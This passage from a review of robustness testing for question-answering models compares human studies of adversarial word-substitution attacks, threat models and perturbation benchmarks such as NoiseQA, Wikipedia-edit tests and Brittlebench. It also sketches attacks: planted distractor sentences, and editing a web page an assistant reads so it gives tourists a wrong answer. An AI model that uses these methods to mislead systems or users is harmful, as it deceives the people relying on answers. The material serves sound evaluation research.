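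The extra step raised the share of real queries for which the system found any source from 72.2% with the best ordinary search to 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 percentage points. For the machine-written keywords, the gain was 32.9 points, so a tester who relied on those keywords would have overestimated the benefit more than twofold. The keywords were short and clipped like real searches, but they used a richer vocabulary than real users did.

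Hussain and Nielbo report a larger gap in their main comparison, where over 90% of machine-written queries appear to need the language model's help, compared with 27.8% of real ones. This probably overstates the difference, because the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search finds nothing, and by that standard their coverage figures imply roughly 40% for the machine-written keywords.

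Language models that simulate users in longer conversations also differ from real users, but not always in the same way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 1.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer were short, compared with 29.0% of real people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated messages were similar in length to real ones but about twice as likely to contain polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you" (39.2% against 19.9%). A tester therefore has to check several properties. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares the number of words and turns, readability, variety of vocabulary and grammar errors. Even a match on all of these would not prove that the simulated questions are about the same things as real ones.

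### How the four senses come apart

The table applies the four senses to six altered versions of the Ostrey question. We assume that the versions marked "from a log" came from users.

| Altered question | Fluent? | Unsuspicious? | Naturally occurring? | Representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When did the town clsoe the bridge to cars?", from a log | No | Usually, since people make such typos | Yes | If typos are as common in the test as in use |
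| The same typo, made by a program | No | Usually | No | If the program matches the real rate of such typos |
| "When did the town shut the bridge to automobiles?", from a substitution attack | Yes, though many such swaps are not | Perhaps | No | Unlikely, since the attack picks words that mislead the model |
| "In what year did the municipality prohibit automobile traffic on the bridge?", from a language model | Yes | Depends on the reader | No | Only if users write this way |
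| "When did the toon shut the brig tae cars?", from a log | Yes in Scots, no to a checker for standard English | Depends on the reader | Yes | If Scots has its real share of the test |
| "ostrey bridge cars closed year", from a log | No | Usually, in a search box | Yes | If keyword queries have their real share |

Requiring fluency would rule out the logged typo and the keywords, even though some users type them, and would allow the municipal paraphrase, even though perhaps nobody would type it. Requiring fluency doesn't make a test hard either. The machine paraphrases in Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench proved fairly mild. Requiring natural occurrence would rule out the program's typo even if the program's errors matched real ones in kind and frequency.

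### How readers judged nine attacks

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of how people see altered text. Its participants were 378 adults, about half recruited through the survey platform Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, universities and similar channels. Among all participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional-level English and 59 had limited English.

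The texts were reviews of films and services, up to 50 words long. Nine word-substitution attacks had altered them until DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, misclassified their sentiment. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, one at a time. They judged whether each was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four with their originals.

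Participants suspected alterations in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Since each participant saw equal numbers of both, they were right about 69% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy Morris and colleagues had found for TextFooler. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of the changed words.

Clarity averaged 2.60 for the altered texts and 3.44 for the originals, on a scale where 2 meant "barely clear", 3 "almost clear" and 4 "very clear". Meaning preservation averaged 2.11, on a scale where 1 meant the altered text did not keep the original's meaning, 2 that it "somehow" did and 4 that it did. Clarity and suspicion were closely related. People suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which was not much higher than the rate for the originals.

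The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Suspected | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
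| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

BAE and CLARE were among the least suspicious attacks, but readers gave their texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Like QA-Attack, both use a language model to suggest replacements, and it can suggest "bad" for "good" because both words fit most sentences about films. A text can therefore look natural because the attack chose a word that fits the sentence but changes its meaning. TextFooler's texts raised more suspicion but usually kept the right label. A tester who filtered only for suspicion would wrongly prefer BAE or CLARE to TextFooler.

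People also labeled the original texts, which provides a baseline that Adversarial GLUE's filtering lacked. They disagreed with the recorded label for 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' results on grammar are harder to trust. They report that people found errors in 38.9% of the altered texts, but more often in texts they took for originals than in those they suspected had been altered, and less often when more words had changed. BERTAttack had the fewest reported errors when people saw its texts alone (23.7%) but the most added errors when people compared them with the originals (55.4%). CLARE had the most reported errors (53.8%) but the fewest added errors (16.4%). People were asked whether a text respected grammar rules, and all these oddities would make sense if the analysis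 had counted "yes" as an error. Until someone checks this against the raw answers, which are public, the conclusion that grammar errors don't make people suspicious is doubtful.

The comparison with the originals used a different question, so this problem would not affect it. People said the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. This supports Dyrmishi and colleagues' view that a grammar checker can't replace human readers.

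The study covers short English reviews, not questions. Its texts were also spread evenly across levels of alteration, so its averages don't describe what each attack would typically produce. All nine attacks date from 2018 to 2021, before current language models, which can rewrite a whole sentence instead of swapping words one at a time.

### Studies since 2025

Recent human checks of machine-written perturbations mostly concern validity. In *SAGE* (2026), people checked whether each of 350 machine-written variants of test questions made the intended kind of change, had the correct label and had only one right answer. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), three graduate-level annotators checked whether altered maths questions kept their meaning and answer. They confirmed 98% of a sample of successful alterations that the better of two checking models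 had accepted. Neither check covered whether anyone would write such questions.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested whether people notice changes made to academic papers to mislead language models that write peer reviews. It reports that synonym swaps were hard to detect even for readers who knew the text might have been altered. This seems to contradict Dyrmishi and colleagues, but an unusual word may be much easier to miss in a technical paper than in a two-line film review. Synonym swaps are also the older kind of perturbation. No study as broad as Dyrmishi and colleagues' seems to have tested yet how natural people find questions rewritten by current models.

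### Whether an attacker needs natural text

Many researchers treat naturalness as part of what makes an attack realistic. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that a practical attack should be unnoticeable and grammatical, since people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also says that people must not easily notice the changes, but that asking people is too expensive, so attacks rely on automatic measures.

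This requirement came from work on images, where a tiny change to the pixels can fool a model without any visible difference. But even there, it's not clear that attackers need it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that a security test should state what the attacker can do and base this on a real threat. They distinguish five sets of rules:

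- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker may change the input visibly if its content survives. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright detector, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may supply anything that looks or sounds real to a person, such as an innocent-sounding voicemail that makes a voice assistant unlock a door.
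- Content-constrained input: the attacker may supply anything that carries a certain content, as a spammer does with an advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may supply anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes and found no convincing case. Being subtle often helps an attacker, but one who can't be subtle will usually do something cruder. A common example is a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over would be easier. An attacker may not need to alter anything. Someone who wants a wrong answer about the Ostrey bridge could ask ordinary questions until the model makes a mistake.

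Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about text. Someone posting abuse online wants to get past an automatic filter and still have people understand the message. Writing "foo lish" for "foolish" may achieve both, and it doesn't matter that readers can see the change. Attacks that substitute near-synonyms can do worse because they lose the message. People rated how well the abuse survived, using a scale up to 2, and gave TextFooler's versions an average of 0.87 and those from Chen and colleagues' cruder attack 1.98. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the message and using few queries above fluency and small changes.

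Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for systems that interact with people. A fake news story has to fool its readers as well as the detector, and one full of nonsense names won't. Chen and colleagues partly concede this, saying that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the threat. They still disagree, mostly about which threats matter, and that depends on whether a person will see the text and whether that person's suspicion would stop the attack.

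### Ordinary use and hostile use

In question answering, what counts as natural depends on who writes the altered text and where it goes. A user who asks when a bridge closed isn't trying to hide anything, so a test of ordinary use should represent the questions users write, even if they are ungrammatical or look odd. An obvious typo belongs in the test if users make it.

Now suppose someone wants an assistant to give tourists the wrong year, and edits the town's web page, which the assistant uses as its passage. The edit has to be unsuspicious if the page's owner would remove strange text, but not if nobody reads the page before the assistant does. Either way, it doesn't have to be common or resemble anything ordinary people write. It still has to be valid. Replacing 2004 with another year may create a serious security problem, but it doesn't test how well the model reads.

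The two kinds of test can lead to different choices of model. In Gilmer and colleagues' paper, one of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, argues that a test should approximate the conditions in which people will use the model, including how often an attacker is present. If that share is p, then

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy in ordinary use + p × accuracy under attack

Suppose one model scores 90% in ordinary use and 20% under attack, while another scores 86% and 60%. The second is more accurate overall only if attackers write more than about 9% of the questions. For a pair of image models that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the break-even share was 7.1%.

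## Perturbations taken from what people write and say

A tester can collect perturbations that people have already produced instead of inventing them. Several benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps the old versions of its articles, so anyone can look up how editors changed those passages. Questions are harder to collect because few people publish what they type or say to a machine. Some researchers have therefore asked people to retype benchmark questions or read them aloud, and others have paid people to edit them.

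### Passages from Wikipedia's edit history

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, turned Wikipedia edits into robustness tests for six benchmarks. Their program works in four steps:

1. Download the edit history of each article that the benchmark uses, and compare each version with the one before it.
2. Where an editor changed a paragraph, save the old and new paragraphs as a pair, provided both are longer than 500 characters.
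3. Find the benchmark passages that match an old paragraph word for word. If a passage matches several pairs, choose one at random.
4. Replace the passage with the new paragraph, and keep only the questions whose recorded answers all still appear in it.

The questions and gold answers stay the same. Suppose an editor changed "closed it to cars in 2004" in the Ostrey article to "banned motor traffic from it in 2004 after a campaign by residents". The program would keep the question about the closure because "2004" is still in the passage. It only searches for the answer string, so it would also keep the question if the editor had moved "2004" to a sentence about a festival.

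Wu and colleagues first tested 16 encoder-only models (the family that includes BERT), which mark an answer in the passage instead of writing one. Relative to each model's original score, F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% on SQuAD and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD2.0. The largest drop on any part of these sets was 3.06%, for an ALBERT model on the SQuAD2.0 questions that have an answer. Ten of the 16 models did slightly better on the SQuAD2.0 questions without an answer, perhaps because the edits made them a little more likely to conclude that the answer was missing.

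Larger models were about as robust to these edits. An earlier version of the same paper, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), also tested four of Google's Flan-T5 models and seven large language models. Nearly all the scores changed by less than 1.4%, and a few rose. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score fell by 5.4% on SQuAD2.0.

Artificial perturbations usually lowered performance more than real Wikipedia edits did. DistilBERT lost 0.6% on SQuAD under the real edits and between 1.3% and 28% under 16 artificial perturbations, which included typos, deleted words and rewritten passages. Some of the artificial changes made questions unanswerable, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, a typical Wikipedia edit seems to be a mild perturbation.

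### Which edits cause failures

To find out why models failed, Wu and colleagues collected 384 SQuAD2.0 questions that at least one encoder-only model answered correctly from the original passage but wrongly from the edited one. They compared these with 384 questions that every model answered correctly from both versions. They then sorted a sample of the edits by the editor's apparent purpose, such as copy editing, adding information, updating a fact or vandalism.

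The purpose of an edit made little difference. Copy editing, which covers rephrasing and corrections to grammar, spelling or tone, appeared in over 40% of the failures, but it is also among the most common kinds of edit. The mix of purposes was similar in failures, in successes and in 85 cases where an edit, sometimes vandalism, turned wrong answers into right ones. An edit's size in bytes also had almost no correlation with failure.

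The location of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, editors had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 34.5% of failures, compared with 71.5% of successes. The odds of failure were therefore almost five times as high when an edit changed that sentence. Measuring the size of an edit only by the number of changed characters would miss this effect, because a short edit next to the answer may do more harm than a long one far from it.

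Still, about a third of the failures occurred even though the answer sentence was intact, and some involved questions that had no answer sentence. In one case, a vandal changed "World War II" to "World War V" in an article about Jacksonville, Florida. The question asked what the city suffered from after World War I, which the passage doesn't cover. Two models had correctly called the question unanswerable before the edit, but afterward they answered "rapid urban sprawl", which the original passage links to World War II.

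### Whether people could still answer

Wu and colleagues removed duplicates from the failures, which left 210, and gave people only the edited passages and the questions. Two people answered each question, and a third settled disagreements. Their answers matched the recorded ones in 86% of cases, so most of these failures were model errors.

Of the 29 cases in which people failed, 26 were questions with no answer in the passage. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might have failed on these even with the original passage. That is plausible, but nobody tested people on the originals. The edit itself may therefore have made the question invalid in anywhere from about 1% to 14% of failures.

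Wu and colleagues ran the same check on the 16 artificial perturbations, using 50 questions for each on which GPT-3.5 had failed. The share that people answered correctly ranged from 28% to 74%, with an average of 57%, compared with 86% for the real edits. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the real edits had caused at least one of 16 older models to fail, whereas the artificial ones had caused GPT-3.5 to fail. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so a larger share of its failures probably comes from questions that are hard or broken. Real edits may well be valid more often, but the gap could overstate the difference.

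### Two test sets built from failures

Since ordinary edits hardly lowered the scores, Wu and colleagues built two harder test sets from the encoder-only models' failures. For each pair of paragraphs, a program counted how often these models succeeded on the old version and failed on the new one, and how often the reverse happened. The direction with more failures became the test, so in some items the "edited" passage is the older one. The program then dropped every question that had caused no failures. Where a passage had several edits, it kept the one with the most remaining questions.

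The first set has 234 questions from SQuAD. The second has 442 from SQuAD2.0, of which 226 have no answer. Wu and colleagues gave both sets to Flan-T5 and 22 large language models, none of which had been used to choose the questions. They counted a language model's reply as correct if it contained a gold answer or, for a question without one, a statement that the question couldn't be answered.

Every model did worse on the edited passages. GPT-4o fell from 93.16% to 85.9% on the first set, a net loss of 17 questions. Falcon-7B had the largest relative drop, 28.28% on the second set, but it started from a low score and fell about 9 percentage points, from 32.81% to 23.53%. Bigger models were not always more robust. On the second set, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 12.1% and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 7.1%.

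These drops are not estimates of what ordinary edits do, because the program kept only edits that had already made some model fail and chose the more harmful direction for each. The unselected results in the 2025 version by Wu and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Model | All edits, SQuAD | First failure set | All edits, SQuAD2.0 | Second failure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | −1.0% | −11.1% | −1.4% | −12.8% |
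| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% | −0.9% | −7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% | +0.4% | −9.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.0% | −12.1% | −0.4% | −10.3% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% | −1.3% | −6.6% |
| Falcon 7B | −0.9% | −6.4% | −5.4% | −28.3% |

Llama 3.1's score hardly changed on Wikipedia edits in general, but it lost a sixth of its correct answers on the failure sets. The failure sets therefore overstate the effect of Wikipedia edits as a whole, though they do show that newer models share some of the older ones' weaknesses.

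An edit to a list of University of Chicago alumni misled both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The question asks which Goldman Sachs chief executive studied there, and the answer is Jon Corzine. The editor added more names, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who had become chief executive of another firm. Both models then changed their answer from Corzine to Winkelreid. The editor was only adding information, but the new name was as effective as a distractor that an attacker might have planted.

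In another case, a passage about a scientific report said that certain authors "are responsible for" assembling other people's contributions, and a copy edit shortened this to say that the authors assemble the contributions. The question asks who is responsible for publishing, which neither version mentions. Mistral labeled the question unanswerable with the original passage, but answered with the coordinating lead authors after the edit.

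### Effects on other benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also applied the ordinary procedure, without selecting for failures, to four more benchmarks and tested up to 11 language models on each. The validity column gives the share of the models' failures in which people could answer the question correctly from the edited passage.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Change in score | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
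| HotpotQA | Needs facts from more than one passage | −0.1% to −2.4% | 88% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no | −3.1% to −5.3% | 72% |
| DROP | Needs counting, arithmetic or comparison | +2.0% to −10.0% | 85.7% |
| TyDi QA | Answer is in the passage | +3.2% to −9.1% | 87.5% |

The 2025 version of the paper gave much larger drops on some of these benchmarks, including an average of 22% on DROP, so anyone citing this work should use the published figures.

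Wu and colleagues attribute the lower validity on BoolQ mostly to the original questions, some of which were ambiguous or had no answer in the passage even before the edit. For example, the answer to one question, whether you need a visa to visit Oman, depends on who is travelling. The filter may also have worked less well on BoolQ, because searching a passage for the answer string can protect a date or a name but not a "yes" or "no". If an editor changed "cyclists still use it" to "cyclists used it until 2015", the answer to "Can you cycle across the bridge at Ostrey?" would change, but a string search wouldn't detect the change.

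### Training on real edits

Wu and colleagues tried to make six encoder-only models more robust by adding about 5,300 edited passages to their training data. DistilBERT appeared to benefit most, with its drop on the first failure set shrinking from 32% to 18%. Its F1 score rose from 47.6 to 51.9 on the edited passages but fell from 70.5 to 63.4 on the originals, so about 7 of the 11 points by which the gap narrowed came from doing worse on the originals.

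DeBERTa gained 3.1 points on the edited passages and lost only 0.7 on the originals, while RoBERTa-large gained nothing on the edited passages and lost 3.1 points on the originals.

Even the real gains are hard to interpret, because the failure sets contain questions that these same models had answered correctly with the original passage and incorrectly with the edited one. Any retrained model makes slightly different mistakes, so it would tend to do worse on the originals and better on the edited passages even if it had learned nothing from the new data. This could help explain why training on artificial typos and word changes also improved the results, sometimes by more than training on real edits. Retraining the models on ordinary data with a different random seed would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

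For large language models, Wu and colleagues put two pairs of original and edited passages in the prompt as examples. The results were mixed, and the size of the drop was again misleading:

- Llama 3.2 3B's drop on the second set shrank from 10.3% to 0.5%, but its score on the edited passages stayed at 43.44%. It had only become worse on the originals.
- OLMo-7B's drop on the first set shrank from 8.1% to 0.6%, although its score on the edited passages fell from 82.9% to 76.1%.
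- Mistral 7B did improve on the first set. It gained 4.7 points on the edited passages and lost less than a point on the originals.
- Qwen2.5 3B got worse on both kinds of passage in the first set, and its drop grew from 13.0% to 22.4%.

Users care about a model's score on the text it will actually receive, so testers should report that score as well as the drop in score.

### Limits of the Wikipedia method

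Editors wrote the passages in this method for their own purposes, so the passages are naturally occurring, but they aren't necessarily representative. The same paragraph can normally be the "old" version in more than one edit only if someone restored it in between. So when a passage has several edits to choose from, most of them were undone. The test gives vandalism that lasted two minutes as much weight as a revision that stayed up for years.

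It also changes each passage by only one edit. An assistant that reads Wikipedia today gets a page with every edit made since the page was copied for the benchmark, and these may add up to a much larger change. The questions never change, so the method can't test how well a model handles the way users write.

The method is cheap because a program does everything except the human checks, for which Wu and colleagues paid 40 pence per item. But it works only for benchmarks built on text with a public edit history. DROP doesn't record its articles' titles, so a language model had to guess them. Some models may have memorised the benchmarks, which would make them appear more robust than they are. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail on such edits.

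### Questions spoken, typed and translated

A question's wording can also change before it reaches the model, because a speech recogniser mistranscribes it, a user mistypes it or a program mistranslates it. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of all three kinds of error on the same 1,190 SQuAD questions. For each kind, they made an artificial version of the questions using only programs and a more natural version that involved people. They left the passages unaltered.

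The table shows how they made each version and the F1 scores of two of the four models they tested.

| How the question reached the model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Speech, artificial: a synthetic voice reads it and Google's recogniser transcribes it | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Speech, natural: a person reads it and the same recogniser transcribes it | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Typing, artificial: a program replaces letters with neighbouring ones | 73.6 | 77.0 |
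| Typing, natural: a person retypes it | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Translation, artificial: a program translates it into German and back | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Translation, natural: Google translates a professional's German version into English | 80.0 | 82.1 |

The artificial tests ranked the problems in the wrong order. In them, typing did the most damage, and speech lowered RoBERTa's score by only 3 points. In the tests involving people, speech did by far the most damage, and typing lowered RoBERTa's score by just 1 point. A company that relied on the artificial tests would have worked on typos when speech input was the bigger problem for its users.

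Much of this discrepancy comes from the difference in error rates. The typing program altered each word with a probability of 25%, and about 24% of the words came out wrong, compared with 7% when people typed. The people could see the original question but not what they were typing, so they couldn't correct their mistakes, yet almost half of their questions contained no errors. The synthetic speech led to too few errors because it was too clear. The recogniser got 17% of its words wrong, compared with 31% for human speakers.

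For BERT, the percentage of wrong words explains most of the difference in lost F1. The model lost between 0.4 and 0.6 points per percentage point of wrong words, whether the errors came from typing or speech and whether they were real or artificial. For RoBERTa, the kind of error seems to matter too. By the same rough measure, real speech errors did about twice as much damage as artificial ones, and real typos about half as much. Matching the real error rate would therefore have corrected only part of the problem.

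BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on the original questions, but RoBERTa scored 6.5 points higher on questions that people had spoken.

Ravichander and colleagues read 50 of the questions that BERT had answered correctly as text but not after speech recognition. In 14% of them, the transcript differed from the original only in punctuation, which speech recognisers usually leave out. Removing punctuation from all the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. Other transcripts left out names or included names that weren't in the original. In a question about how many Panthers defence players had been selected for the Pro Bowl, "Panthers" became "Santa's".

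Another 28% of the transcripts made no sense. These are not valid perturbations, because a person who saw only the transcript couldn't find the answer either. They still matter to the speaker, who gets a wrong answer whichever program caused the error. Tests of the whole system should include them, but if only the question-answering model is being tested, people should check the transcripts and remove the ones that make no sense.

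BERT's score depended heavily on the choice of recogniser. It scored 67.1 on Google's transcripts and 43.6 on Kaldi's. Kaldi, an open-source recogniser with a fixed vocabulary, wrote a placeholder for at least one unknown word in about half the questions.

Scores also varied between speakers. Among synthetic voices, all the models did best with an American accent, for which the recogniser had been optimised, and worst with a British one. When four people (two with Indian accents, one with a Russian accent and one with a Scottish one) read the same 100 questions, each model's score varied considerably between them. Four speakers are too few to separate the effect of accent from that of fluency or microphone. In translation, scores fell only a little for questions translated from German, but sharply for those translated from Thai and Arabic.

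NoiseQA's human versions are only partly natural. The typing and recognition errors were accidental, but the people were working from questions that somebody else had written. Someone talking to a voice assistant would be unlikely to ask "What has a Lama determined to do?", one of the questions in the set. The speakers also read standard English from a prompt, so their recordings capture accents but not dialect words, dialect grammar, or the hesitations and rambling of ordinary speech. The translated questions are also only partly natural, because they began in English.

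The set avoids the selection problem of Wu and colleagues' failure sets because nobody chose its questions for being hard. Its scores therefore estimate average-case accuracy for these speakers, typists and recognisers. But recording and retyping take people's time, so only three people produced each human version. The scores are also out of date, because the four models date from 2017 to 2019 and both speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since then.

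The warning about artificial noise still applies to newer tests. In 2026, for example, Hu and colleagues altered written questions to imitate speech. A tester would need to compare the number and kind of errors in these imitations with those in transcripts of real speech to know whether the models would lose as much accuracy when people spoke their questions.

### Edits written on request

A tester can also pay people to write perturbations. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, did this with BoolQ and called the results "natural perturbations", meaning that they were written by people rather than by a rule-based program. The edits had to be proper English, so they are fluent. However, they are not naturally occurring, because people wrote them for a dataset, and nothing suggests they are representative of what users ask.

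Khashabi and colleagues showed each crowdworker a passage, a question and its answer, and asked the worker to reverse the answer by adding or removing up to four terms in the question. Given the Ostrey passage, a worker might change "Did the town close the bridge to cars?" to "Did the town close the bridge to cyclists?", which turns the answer from yes to no.

Many of the edits therefore make the old gold answer incorrect, so they are not valid perturbations as defined here, and a tester can't score them against that answer. They are closer to Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets.

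Khashabi and colleagues therefore collected new answers. Three other workers answered each edited question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". The researchers dropped questions on which the workers disagreed or which most of them found unanswerable. These workers could see all the versions of a question together, which might have helped them understand unclear ones. So other workers answered each remaining question on its own, and the researchers again dropped those without agreement. The final set has about 17,000 questions, based on 4,000 originals.

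RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 15% on questions that people had edited in this way, although people found them no harder than the originals. Part of that drop may come from the editing process. Workers had to revise each question until a copy of RoBERTa trained on BoolQ gave the correct answer low confidence. The copy didn't have to answer wrongly, but this requirement still favoured questions that were difficult for RoBERTa. As with Wu and colleagues' failure sets, the drop doesn't estimate how often small changes by ordinary users would cause errors.

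The main purpose of the edited questions was to train models more cheaply. Each one cost $0.20, compared with perhaps $0.60 for writing a question from scratch, so the cost ratio r was about 0.33. If a new question costs 1 unit and each group contains one original and c − 1 edited versions, then C groups cost

budget = (1 + (c − 1) × r) × C

With groups of four questions and r = 0.33, each group costs about 2 units, so a budget of 1,500 units buys about 750 groups, or 3,000 questions, instead of 1,500 separate ones.

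At this price, Khashabi and colleagues estimate that training on the groups raises accuracy by about 10% on a set of expert-edited BoolQ questions and by about 5% on yes/no questions from another benchmark. They found worthwhile gains as long as an edited question cost no more than about 60% as much as a new one. When the two cost the same, models trained on either did about equally well, so most of the benefit came from getting more questions for the same money.

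The tests are fairly small, with 339 questions in the expert-edited set and 260 from the other benchmark, and they cover only yes/no questions and one model, RoBERTa-large. Written edits cost $0.20 each, so collecting thousands is affordable, but crowdworkers trying to reverse an answer by changing a few words will produce few of the typos, digressions and missing words that real users do.

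## What it can mean for a perturbation to be aggressive

The ordinary Wikipedia edits that Wu and colleagues collected barely lowered scores on SQuAD, so a tester who is looking for weaknesses may want something harsher. There are four ways to make a test more aggressive:

- Raise the dose, for example by putting a typo in half of the words instead of a tenth.
- Combine several kinds of change, such as typos, missing words and stray quotation marks in one question.
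- Add content that competes with the correct answer, such as a sentence about another bridge that closed in another year.
- Search harder, by trying more altered versions on the model and keeping the one that does the most damage.

A search is a way of choosing perturbations, so a tester can use it with any of the other three.

### Large edits can be harmless and small ones decisive

Suppose a tester adds 300 words about Ostrey's cheese market to the passage about the bridge, without mentioning cars or dates. The passage is now about twelve times as long, but the added text contains no year that a model could confuse with 2004.

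Now suppose the tester adds only "Melbury closed its bridge to cars in 1996." These eight words repeat most of the question but give a different year. A model that picks out a year near the words "closed", "bridge" and "cars" will answer 1996, although the correct answer is still 2004. So the size of an edit is a poor guide to how aggressive it is, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that size had almost no correlation with failure.

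### Four families of change in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to compare many kinds of change on the same questions. In its October 2026 version, they ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three from the Qwen3 family and three from the Llama 3 family. The changes fall into four families:

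- Word-level changes include typos, deleted small words, merged or split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of up to ten spaces inserted at random.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything that GPT-4o chooses.

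Some perturbations add errors at a high rate. The typo program gives each word a 50% chance of an error, whereas the people who retyped questions for NoiseQA got about 7% of their words wrong.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on the original questions and the percentage points they lost under each family. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
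|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each family's loss is the loss from its most harmful change. For Claude, the worst word-level change was the runs of spaces, and for GPT-5 it was typos. Averaged over all six word-level changes, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Claude's loss of 1.9 points under padding came from quotation marks, while extra spaces and line breaks slightly raised its score. Taking the worst change also makes the word-level family look more harmful than the others, because its worst is picked from six changes and theirs from three each.

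The benchmarks also differ greatly. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level loss ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting many testers use to save money, so its scores are a lower bound on what it can do. It scored below Qwen3 32B even on the original questions. Its losses were also oddly similar across changes. Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding family each lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. Even spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude and at most 1.1 for the open models. Losses this uniform might come partly from some difference between the runs rather than from the changes themselves. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

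A tiny edit, adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt, caused the largest loss in the table. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below chance. The model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form, since the scoring program accepts only an option inside an answer tag. Such failures would still be bad for a user, but they aren't the same as misunderstanding the question.

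Two of the open models were also tested on GSM8K, where they write out an answer. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Qwen's starting score is surprisingly low, given that Zhuo and colleagues measured 95.6% for the similar Qwen3-30B, so these swings may also depend on how the program collected the answers. On a test of writing computer code, word-level changes brought both models' scores close to zero because they copied the broken words into their programs, and code with names like "numbe r" won't run even if its logic is right.

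### Why machine paraphrases do little damage

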